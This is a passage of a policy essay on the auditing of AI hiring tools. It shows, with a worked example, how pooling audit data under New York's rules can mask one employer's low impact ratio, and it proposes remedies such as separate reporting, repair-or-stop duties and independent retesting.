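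Box-ticking is the hardest problem to solve, because a company can meet a duty on paper without changing anything that matters. *Between Niti and Nyaya* cites a review that could verify from public records that US agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Even a completed audit can hide a fault. New York lets employers that use the same tool combine their data. Suppose a small employer's tool passes 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.60. The employer combines its 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants with 9,000 of each from a larger employer, where the rates are 50 and 45 percent. The combined rate for women is 43.5 percent, so the small employer can publish a ratio of 0.87, which looks fine.

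Lawmakers could require each employer to show its own figures beside the combined ones. If a figure below 0.8 automatically triggered a duty to act, employers would still be tempted to aim for 0.81, and a tool can pass that test while rejecting people for reasons unrelated to the job. A more flexible rule would require the company to repair the tool, stop using it or publish its reasons for doing neither, and would let an authority or court reject weak reasons. An independent tester would then have to retest the tool. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements worked much like this, with agreed targets and an independent reviewer.
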